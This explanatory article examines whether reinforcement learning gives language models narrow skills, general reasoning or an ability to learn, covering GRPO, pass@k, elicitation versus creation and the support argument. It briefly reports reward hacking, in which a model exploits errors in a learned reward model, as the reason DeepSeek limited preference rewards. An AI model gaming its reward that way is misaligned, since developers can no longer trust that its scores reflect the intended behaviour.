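# What reinforcement learning teaches a language model: skills, general reasoning, or the ability to learn

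## The reinforcement learning phase and the dispute over its purpose

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it try things and giving it a numerical reward for what works. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use RL late in training, after the model has learned from a great deal of text. It usually raises scores in mathematics and programming, but what else the model gains from it is an open question. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, whether RL is "supposed to be teaching the model skills" or is meant to teach "meta-learning".

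A skill in this sense is a procedure that works on one kind of task, such as operating a particular spreadsheet program, and does not help with others. Meta-learning is training that improves later learning. For a language model, this mostly means getting better at learning an unfamiliar task from the instructions, examples and error messages in front of it. A third answer, between these two, is that RL teaches a general way of reasoning, which includes splitting a problem into parts, checking results and abandoning an approach that fails. Amodei replied that Anthropic trains on many tasks to get generalisation, much as developers once did with text.

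The answer affects what developers should train models on. Separate skills would each need their own training tasks, while a general way of reasoning or an ability to learn could carry over from a smaller selection of tasks. The answer would also help predict how models will behave on tasks they were not trained to do.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and RL

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first phase, developers run the model over trillions of tokens and at each position compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and each update adjusts the model's internal parameters (its weights) to reduce the loss. Nobody needs to label the text, and a thousand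 tokens supply about a thousand corrections.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next in most pipelines. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or by another model, and train on these demonstrations with the same token-by-token loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) argued that a model trained to replicate human solutions can do no better than those solutions and cannot explore better routes that no human would take. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this limit as a reason for skipping supervised fine-tuning in one of its models.

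In RL, the model gets a prompt without an example answer to copy. It generates an attempt, called a rollout, by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities, and a scoring procedure gives the finished attempt a numerical score. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective as the expected reward, scaled by a constant, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is typically the fine-tuned model that RL started from. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is meant to keep the language fluent and discourage the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

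In RL, a rollout of 30,000 tokens may receive a single number as its reward, whereas a text of that length would supply 30,000 corrections in pre-training. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes such feedback as weak but scalable. It lists as an unsolved question when a right-or-wrong reward carries enough information and when training needs richer labels. The model also generates its own training data in RL. Because RL reinforces only attempts that the model produced, much of the dispute is about what the model could produce beforehand.

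In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained an open model family of the same name, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. They used supervised fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and completions, then tuning on preferences between responses, then RL on problems with checkable answers. In their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the RL stage raised the score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%. The score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, barely changed (55.4% to 55.5%). To find out what an RL phase did, researchers compare the resulting model with the base model, which is the language model after pre-training and before the RL phase under study. Some base models have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which case the comparison starts from a model that has already imitated many worked solutions.

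### Rewards from people and rewards from checks

The first widely used form of RL for language models took its reward from human opinion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers had people compare outputs, then used their preferences to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. People cannot rate every rollout in a long training run, so a second model, called the reward model, scores the rollouts instead. In the version Raschka describes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, annotators rank four responses to each prompt. The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, and it learns to predict the annotators' rankings.

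Lambert and colleagues named a variant without a reward model RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The language model earns a reward only if an automatic check confirms that its completion is correct. The check compares the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or runs code against prepared tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes the same distinction between automatically checkable signals and models of human preference.

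Cost is one reason to prefer a check to a reward model. Another is that a reward model only approximates what people want, and in a long enough training run the language model learns to exploit errors in that approximation, which is known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks. It did use them to make its released model, DeepSeek-R1, more helpful and less harmful, but it limited the preference reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second RL stage because it had found that more steps with that reward could lead to hacking.

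The dispute over what RL teaches is mostly about RLVR and the closely related RL on agent tasks, in which the model operates software over many steps (Patel's examples were Excel, Slack and the web browser). When a preference reward makes a model more polite or more cautious, the change is roughly what the annotators asked for. A rise in the share of mathematics problems solved is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a new procedure or may only be using an old one more often.

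### One step of GRPO

By late 2025, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) had become what *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" of RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RL from human feedback, that needs less computing power. Such algorithms need a baseline, an estimate of how much reward to expect on a given prompt, because a correct answer deserves less credit on an easy question than on a hard one. PPO gets this estimate from a second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same prompt several times and uses the average reward as the baseline.

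One step begins with a batch of prompts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a research model that it trained by RL alone, DeepSeek-AI used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. A checker gives every rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. (R1-Zero also received a reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags.) The algorithm then computes for each rollout *i* an advantage, which measures how the rollout did relative to the others on the same prompt:

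*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution also becomes more probable. To limit the change, the algorithm tracks the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set range. The KL penalty also pulls the model back towards the reference model, although many implementations now omit it. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 such steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts.

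If 1 of 16 rollouts on a prompt succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.0625/0.242 ≈ −0.26. The sixteen advantages sum to zero, so the strong push toward the success balances the weak pushes away from the failures. These figures use a divisor of 16 in the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does; software that divides by 15 gives +3.75 and −0.25. Other success counts give the following results.

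| Successes among 16 rollouts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

GRPO updates the model more strongly on the rarer outcome in a group of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this as one of GRPO's biases and explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A single lucky success on a hard problem therefore has a strong effect on the model, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

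If all 16 rollouts for a prompt fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. At R1-Zero's later length limit, the model can generate about a million tokens on such a question without learning from it. The same happens when all 16 succeed, though the model then has less left to learn from the question.

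*DAPO* (2025) deals with these silent groups by dynamic sampling, which draws more prompts than the batch needs and discards those with a success rate of 0 or 1, so that every remaining prompt has some effect. This does not help on the discarded prompts. One can also keep sampling on a single prompt until the group contains both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of samples as 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is the model's success rate on that prompt. That is 3 samples for *p* = 0.5 and 200 for *p* = 0.005, and the number grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (August 2026) is another attempt to modify dynamic sampling so that hard prompts count for more.

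Clay and colleagues deliberately produced the failure by training models with an all-or-nothing reward for writing out one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. This toy task cannot show what happens in a large run with thousands of varied problems, where progress on easy prompts may raise the success rate on hard ones. It does isolate the mechanism behind the failure. That mechanism depends on the reward, because partial credit for near misses can give the model a signal to learn from when an all-or-nothing reward gives none.

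### Counting success over many attempts

Whether a group of 16 rollouts contains a success depends on what the model can do in 16 tries, and researchers have a standard measure for that. For pass@k, a model gets *k* attempts at each problem, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, and the score is the share of problems solved. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. On a problem with success rate *p* per attempt, all *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

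1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used the measure to grade Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, and shows three problems that Codex solved at rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At 0.17, ten attempts bring the chance of a solution to 84%. At 0.005, ten attempts give only 5%, a hundred give 39% and a thousand give 99%. A model with a success rate of 0.005 would appear unable to solve the problem in an ordinary test. In GRPO with 16 rollouts per group, about 92% of its groups would give no training signal.

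A benchmark score averages these chances over all the problems, and it can rise steeply with more attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. So for about two fifths of the problems, the model could produce a correct program but usually did not.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so pass@k has to be estimated from data, and Chen and colleagues point out that putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. They instead draw *n* attempts, with *n* at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of *k* from the *n* includes at least one correct attempt: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in 200 attempts and *k* = 100, this gives 50%, because a random half of the attempts has a 50% chance of including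 the one success. Using the observed success rate gives 39%.

The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the samples are, depends on the *k* in pass@k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature can therefore favour one at small *k* and the other at large *k*. A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. Codex-S, a fine-tuned version, solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests picked the best of 100 samples, but 44.5% when the sample was chosen by the model's own average log-probability per token. A user without tests gets much less from 100 attempts than pass@100 suggests, so training that lets a model solve on the first attempt what used to take a hundred is valuable even if the base model could already solve the same problems with enough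 attempts.

### How reasoning models brought RL to the fore

*DeepSeekMath* raised that possibility as early as February 2024. In its experiments, RL improved the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model when the model's most common answer across several attempts was graded, but it did not raise pass@k. The DeepSeek team inferred that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They suspected this was partly because they had used only questions from the earlier fine-tuning stage and a simple sampling method.

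The subject drew wide attention on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI credited a large-scale RL algorithm that, in its words, teaches the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". That is a claim about general reasoning, and outsiders could do little to examine it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted the following week that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked.

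DeepSeek-R1 changed this in January 2025, because DeepSeek released the weights and described the method. Its sibling R1-Zero is more useful for the dispute. DeepSeek-AI took the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and applied GRPO with rule-based rewards. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, and to 86.7% with a vote over several answers. The responses grew longer without any reward for length. They also included more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek-AI took this as evidence that the model had developed reasoning strategies without being taught them.

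No fine-tuning came between the base model and R1-Zero, so the entire gain came from the RL phase. But pass@1 does not show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A problem the base model solved once in fifty attempts and one it could never have solved would both usually count as failures before RL and as new successes afterwards. R1 is even harder to interpret because its training alternated between fine-tuning and RL. It was first fine-tuned on thousands of example conversations, then trained with RL, then fine-tuned on selected outputs together with other data, and then trained with RL again using both checks and preference rewards.

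Other developers followed. Writing around the release of OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025, Raschka contrasted the interest in reasoning models with the muted reception of GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, both trained without explicit RL for reasoning. He cited OpenAI staff as saying that o3 had taken ten times as much training compute as o1. By early 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic saw scores improve steadily with the length of RL training on a wide variety of tasks, well beyond mathematics contests. The amount of RL had grown a great deal in eighteen months, but in August 2026 Clay and colleagues wrote that researchers still disputed whether RL can train a model to do something new or only makes the base model's existing correct behaviour more frequent.

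## Skills, general reasoning and learning to learn: what each claim says

The dispute over RL is about both what kind of ability it improves (separate skills, a general way of reasoning, or the ability to learn) and whether the base model already had that ability. Answering one question does not settle the other, so each needs its own definitions and evidence.

### What each claim predicts

All three claims depend on the concept of a task family, a set of tasks that follow the same rules and that one procedure can solve. Quadratic equations with different coefficients form a family because the quadratic formula solves all of them. The formula is a skill because it works on this family but doesn't help with other kinds of task, such as crosswords.

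If RL teaches skills, the model should improve on new problems from the families it trained on and nowhere else. If RL teaches general reasoning, the model should also do better on its first attempt at problems from families it didn't train on. If RL teaches the model to learn, its results in an untrained family should improve more from one attempt to the next than they did before RL, provided it can see its earlier attempts and their outcomes. Its first attempt may be no better than before.

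| What RL taught | First attempt, trained families | First attempt, untrained families | Gain over later attempts, untrained families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| General reasoning | Higher | Higher | No prediction |
| Learning to learn | No prediction | No prediction | Higher |

Suppose a model, before RL, solves 20% of puzzles from a family it wasn't trained on at the first attempt and 30% at the fifth. If the figures after RL are 40% and 50%, the model reasons better but learns no faster. If they are 20% and 50%, it has become better at learning. One training run can produce both improvements, so a result may fit more than one row of the table. The model's weights stay fixed during these tests, so any learning takes place in the context window, the text the model can draw on while it answers.

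The boundaries between families of tasks are partly a matter of judgement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation dealt with this problem when it built a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Researchers could apply the same test to other tasks, although the lengths would depend on the programming language and what its libraries contain.

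### Measuring the gain between attempts

Pass@k rises with *k* even if the model learns nothing, so a study of learning needs a comparison with the same number of independent attempts. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this by testing models on both *K* linked turns and *K* separate answers. Only doing better on the linked turns is evidence that the model used what happened earlier.

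In meta-RL, an RL system trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers can score this adaptation by adding up the reward over the first *k* attempts, or by allowing *k* unscored attempts and scoring only the next one. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the unscored attempts to the handful of examples, or "shots", that an image classifier gets of a new category. An attempt spent finding out what a button does lowers the total under the first rule but isn't counted under the second, so the same model can look like a good or a poor learner depending on the rule.

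High starting scores also leave less room for improvement. A model that goes from 40% to 55% gains 15 points and removes a quarter of its errors, while one that goes from 80% to 90% gains 10 points but removes half. Studies that compare models with different first-attempt scores should report both the point gain and the share of errors removed.

### Learning to learn with no better first attempt

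The clearest example of the third claim comes from animal psychology. In experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1949, a monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered food. The same object covered the food for a block of trials, while the objects' left and right positions varied at random, and then a new pair replaced them. On the first trial with each new pair, the monkey could only guess, however much it had practiced. Early on, the monkeys needed many trials to learn which object covered the food. In later blocks, they chose correctly on the second trial more than 95% of the time, according to the review *Structure learning in action* (Braun, Mehring and Wolpert, 2010).

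*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes the same pattern in a neural network trained by RL to choose between two photographs. One photograph in each pair earned a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. For the test, the researchers switched off weight updates and used photographs that had never appeared in training. From the second trial on, a successfully trained network always chose the rewarded photograph, whichever one it had chosen first. Training was unreliable, however. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached this level with one network design and 26% with the other.

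In both cases the learning was narrow, because every new pair followed the same rule as the old ones. Braun and colleagues describe pigeons that had learned to use colour to find a reward. The pigeons adjusted quickly to new colours, but not to a change that made shape the clue. Braun and colleagues found a similar result in their own experiments, in which volunteers reached for targets while a virtual display distorted their hand movements. Compared with people who had not practised, volunteers who had practised with random rotations learned a new rotation much faster, while those who had practised with random mixtures of rotation, shearing and scaling learned it no faster.

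Faster learning on familiar kinds of task is therefore weak evidence for the third claim, that RL teaches a language model to learn in general. The model could have acquired a skill that involves learning but only works on one type of puzzle, such as the routine "try each option once, then repeat what worked". The third claim requires the model to improve faster on kinds of task that the training left out.

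### Elicitation and creation

Whichever ability RL improves, the base model may already have had it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can get the same test scores before training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists three possibilities for a behaviour that appears after RL: the base model lacked it, the base model produced it rarely, or the behaviour appeared in its pre-training text.

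Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget of sampling and computation. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and as creation if it adds new behaviours to the set. The budget is needed because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens a probability above zero. Without it, even a proof that the model would almost never produce would count as something it could already do.

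Li and Liu divide post-training into four regimes. In demonstration-covered elicitation, the base model already produces a behaviour under ordinary sampling, such as keeping to an answer format, and training makes it dependable. In tail reweighting, the base model succeeds only occasionally, and training makes those successes common. Scores can jump in this regime because a rare answer with a high reward can quickly overtake a common answer with a low one. Li and Liu warn that people easily mistake this jump for the creation of a new ability.

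Barrier-crossing discovery concerns behaviours that require a series of unlikely steps. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it produces a full solution once in ten billion attempts on average. Rewarding full solutions more strongly does not help if the model never produces one. Li and Liu argue that a model crosses such barriers when its developers combine reward with something that changes how it generates attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. In the last regime, which they call unsupported, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability, and training needs new information from elsewhere.

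The name of the training method does not determine the regime. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can give a model behaviours it would never have produced, while RL may only amplify behaviours it already had. Li and Liu therefore object to comparing RL with fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations. In the tail-reweighting regime, it is fairer to compare RL with fine-tuning on successes a checker has picked out, because that method also benefits from rare correct attempts.

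Accessible support has a weakness: its boundary depends on the sampling budget. The problem that Codex solved about once in 200 attempts is mostly out of reach with ten attempts and well within reach with a thousand. If RL made the solution reliable, it would count as creating the ability under a budget of ten attempts, but as eliciting it under a budget of a thousand. Li and Liu accept this dependence and present accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single correct way to measure it. A claim that RL created an ability is therefore incomplete without the number of samples and the sampling method that failed to produce the ability before RL.

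Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that does not rely on sampling. They add up the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract the trained model's expected total loss on the same number of new examples. This difference, called excess description length, estimates how much usable information training put into the weights. Suppose a model's loss on yes-or-no questions stays at 1 bit per question and then drops to 0.1 bit. The model has absorbed about 9 bits if the drop comes after 10 examples, and about 9,000 bits if it comes after 10,000. A small figure suggests that training elicited a hidden ability, though they also show that a single example can sometimes resolve much of the uncertainty about a rule. They define the measure for supervised training on labelled examples, so it does not apply directly to RL, where the model generates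 its own data.

### Why the two questions are independent

RL could create each of the three abilities or elicit it from the base model. The clearest case is learning to learn, because models could learn in context before RL was applied to reasoning tasks. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) notes that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Amodei gave Patel an earlier example, from the time of GPT-2. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model continued the pattern, in effect performing a linear regression, though not very well. Pre-training alone had produced this ability, so RL that makes a model better at using its context may only be eliciting it. RL may also create new ability, since *Scaling In-Context Online Learning* notes that studies often find language models unreliable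 at exploring their options without targeted training.

The same applies to general reasoning. A blog post, *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* (2025), argues that RL teaches a model when to test a hypothesis or turn back, using knowledge it already has. Its main evidence is an experiment in which RL on a single mathematics problem greatly improved benchmark scores. One problem cannot teach much algebra, so the author infers that training activated a broader ability that was already present. This inference is reasonable for algebra, but it leaves open whether the improvement extends beyond mathematics. To create general reasoning, RL would have to produce something like a method of checking that the base model never used within the stated budget, and that method would have to help in many families.

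Skills can also be either elicited or newly acquired. Before RL, Qwen2-7B already had a 3.5% chance of writing the film quotation that Clay and colleagues rewarded, so RL only had to elicit it. A model would acquire a new skill if it learned, by trial and error, the commands of a program released after its pre-training.

A result on one question is therefore poor evidence on the other. If the base model can solve the same problems in a thousand attempts, that suggests RL elicited an existing ability, but it doesn't show how widely the elicited behaviour helps. If the model's first attempts improve on families of problems that weren't used in training, that shows RL taught something broad, but the base model may already have had it.

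### Hard cases

Patel put to Amodei an objection, which he attributed with some hesitation to the computer scientist Rich Sutton, that a system with a human-like ability to learn would not need specially built training environments for Excel or a web browser. The subject of such training does not determine what a model learns from it. After RL on Excel tasks, a model may do better only in Excel, in which case it has learned a skill. It may also do better on its first attempt in an unrelated program, perhaps because it has learned to check that each action had the intended effect. Or it may start no better in the unrelated program but need fewer tasks to master it. Another spreadsheet program would be a poor test, because most of the same formulas work there and it arguably belongs to the same family.

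Checking one's own answer can be a skill or general reasoning, depending on the check. Substituting a solution back into an equation is a skill because it works only for equations, while rereading the question to see whether the answer fits is general reasoning because it works almost anywhere. A check before the model submits its answer can raise first-attempt accuracy, whereas a correction after the model is told it was wrong counts towards the gain on later attempts.

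Composition is harder to classify. Suppose a model can reverse a word and can double every letter in a word, each with 90% reliability, but succeeds only 1% of the time at doing one after the other. If the steps were independent, it should succeed about 81% of the time, so it lacks a way of combining them. RL might teach it to combine this particular pair, which would be a skill, or to combine any operations it knows, which comes closer to general reasoning. Testing the model on new operations can distinguish the two, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) includes tests on both unseen skills and new structures. It seems right to say RL created an ability if the combination was out of reach within the budget, even though the model could already do each operation separately.

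The definitions also need to specify what counts as one attempt, as the unfamiliar games in *ARC-AGI-3* show. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. If the whole game is one attempt, a player who works out the rules and wins has succeeded on the first try, and the score doesn't reflect the learning during the game. Treating each level as an attempt makes that learning visible, but the levels also get harder, so a player may be learning even if its success rate stays constant. Counting actions helps, because the benchmark compares the number of actions on each level with the number that people needed. A player without RL training on games provides a further baseline for how hard each level is.

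Backtracking within a single answer is the hardest case to classify. A model may try one route to a proof, run into a contradiction, write "wait" and choose another route. Its weights have not changed and the failed route is in its context, so in a sense it has learned from its own trial. But this also fits the definition of general reasoning. One way to decide is to count each graded submission as one attempt, so that any backtracking before the first submission is reasoning. This rule suits mathematics, where the prompt already contains all the information needed to spot the mistake. It works less well if the model can run code before submitting, because error messages add outside information, as the game's responses do. Studies with such tools should therefore report how many times the model received outside feedback before it submitted an answer.

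The two abilities may also share a mechanism. A model that has learned to abandon a failing line of thought may also become more likely to abandon a failed answer. In that case, first attempts would improve and later gains would grow in families the model was not trained on, and the evidence would support both claims.

### Whether the three abilities form a continuum

A critic could reply that skills, general reasoning and the ability to learn differ only in breadth. A procedure for quadratic equations is a narrow skill, a procedure for algebra is a broader one, and a procedure for any problem would be general reasoning. Learning from feedback could then be one more very broad skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives this view some support, because it places generalisation on a spectrum, from handling new examples of a known task to handling entirely new tasks that share only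 abstract features with earlier ones.

The objection is right that skills and general reasoning differ in how far they transfer, and that any dividing line between them is a convention. Reporting which task families improved, and how distant they were from the training tasks, is more useful than arguing about which label applies. But transfer does not determine how quickly a model improves with experience. Harlow's monkeys learned very quickly within one narrow family, and a model could in principle make good first attempts in a hundred families without improving with practice in any of them.

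*EvaLearn* (2025) measured problem-solving and learning from feedback separately in nine language models. The benchmark has 648 problems, arranged in sequences of seven problems of one type. The models solved each problem on its own in one condition, and in the other they also saw the earlier problems in the sequence, their own answers and detailed feedback. With this added material, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 55.7% to 46.4%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 28.4% to 35.6%. On tasks about ordering steps, GPT-4o and the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering both started at 31.7%, but GPT-4o gained 0.5 points and Claude gained 14.5. In mathematics GPT-4o gained more than Claude (18.0 points against 11.3), so the ability to learn from feedback also varies with the task.

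These results show that higher first-attempt accuracy does not always come with more improvement. They do not show that RL caused the difference, because the models, all from early 2025 or before, also differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-R1's lower score may also reflect difficulty handling long prompts full of old answers rather than a failure to learn.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, come closer to isolating RL because they compared models before and after it. They told each model only that its answer was wrong and asked it to try again, then counted how many of its answers were new. After RL on single attempts, the share of new answers fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for one with 1.5 billion. A model they trained themselves gave the same wrong answer every time on about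 70% of the questions it failed five times in a row. They describe such models as "effective solvers but poor revisers". A new answer can also be wrong, and "try again" gives a model very little to learn from. Still, it is hard to describe training as movement along a single scale when it improves a model's first attempts but makes it more likely to repeat its mistakes.

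## What theory says reward can add

The mathematics of RL sets some limits on how RL can change a model. Most of these limits concern whether RL can create an ability outside the base model's accessible support, the set of behaviours the model can produce within a stated budget. Another argument, about how much information a reward carries, is also relevant to whether what the model learns is narrow or general.

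### The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty

Let *x* be a prompt and *y* a complete response. The base model gives the response a probability *p*₀(*y*|*x*), and the checker gives it a reward *R*(*x*, *y*). RL with a KL penalty looks for the new distribution *q*(*y*|*x*) that maximises

average of *R*(*x*, *y*) under *q* − β Σ *q*(*y*|*x*) log[*q*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)].

The sum is the KL divergence, and β sets the price of each unit of it.

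Li and Liu find the best *q* with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device that here keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each *q*(*y*|*x*) to zero gives

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β(log[*q*(*y*|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*|*x*)] + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for *q* leaves a factor that is the same for every response, which can be written as 1/*Z*(*x*):

*q*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

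This is called an exponential tilt. It multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all responses, makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.1. The probability of each successful response is then multiplied by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. A successful behaviour with a base probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 22.0 against 0.999 for everything else, so its new probability is 22.0/23.0, or about 0.96. One with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 0.00002.

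The KL penalty explains the difference. Raising a behaviour's probability from *p* in the base model to 1 requires a KL divergence of log(1/*p*), which is 6.9 for *p* = 0.001 and 20.7 for *p* = 10⁻⁹. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.69 and 2.07. The reward for success is at most 1, so it can exceed the penalty only for the more common behaviour.

With a smaller β of 0.05, the behaviour that started at 10⁻⁹ would reach about 0.33. Many implementations have no penalty at all. The ideal result is then the base model restricted to its correct responses, so any success rate above zero would rise to 1. But the formula assumes that the training algorithm takes account of every possible response, and in practice it uses only the ones the model samples. Even if DeepSeek had used all of R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts on one prompt, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would have had about a 0.5% chance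 of appearing at least once.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ideal tilt never lowers pass@k on any problem, for any k, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is at least one. If RL lowers pass@k in a real training run, the cause must be something the ideal leaves out, such as limited sampling or interference between problems.

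The tilt can make a model's outputs more varied, even though the effect is usually called sharpening. A revised version of Wu and colleagues' paper includes a counterexample to their original claim that every such update reduces variety. If a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and a right one 10% of the time, multiplying the weight of the right answer by nine makes the two equally likely.

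### The support argument

Wu and colleagues' best-known claim is that RLVR cannot find a correct response that the base model would never produce. They call the set of correct responses with a probability above zero the model's support. Their proof has five steps:

1. RL starts from the base model, so at first the two models give every response the same probability.
2. Each update is an average over responses that the current model samples.
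3. The model never samples a response with a probability of zero, so that response contributes nothing to the update.
4. Its probability is therefore still zero after the update.
5. The same holds for every later update, so training never adds a correct response to the support.

It follows that, with unlimited attempts, the base model would solve every problem that the trained model can solve.

The first step is true by definition, and the second describes standard RLVR, though not training that mixes in solutions from another model. The fourth step is the weak one, because a response that contributes nothing to an update can still change in probability. The update alters weights that the model uses for all its responses. The argument would hold if the model stored a separate probability for each response and only samples of that response could raise it.

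Nor do language models have true zeros, because softmax, the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a value above zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a second version of the argument, in which a response counts as supported only if its probability exceeds a small threshold τ, for example 10⁻⁴. They show that after one update, the probability of a response below the threshold is at most

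γ + (1 − γ) *e*^(1/β) (τ + √(2δ)),

where γ is the share of samples drawn from a separate exploration method and δ is the largest KL divergence from the base model allowed before the update. They conclude that rare responses stay negligible when the KL penalty is strong and there is little exploration.

The bound is too loose to support that conclusion in many realistic cases. It rules something out only when it is below 1, which, with β at 0.1 and no exploration, requires δ to be less than about one billionth. The change from 0.001 to 0.96 in the earlier example has a KL divergence of about 6.4. Even with β at 1 and δ at 0.01, the bound allows a rare response to reach a probability of 0.38. The bound also covers only one update, and R1-Zero's training had 10,400.

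In practice, RL has nothing to reinforce if only complete solutions earn a reward, the model never samples one, and none of its other training helps. Whether RL can create an ability therefore depends largely on how often other training helps.

### Reaching behaviour that the model never sampled

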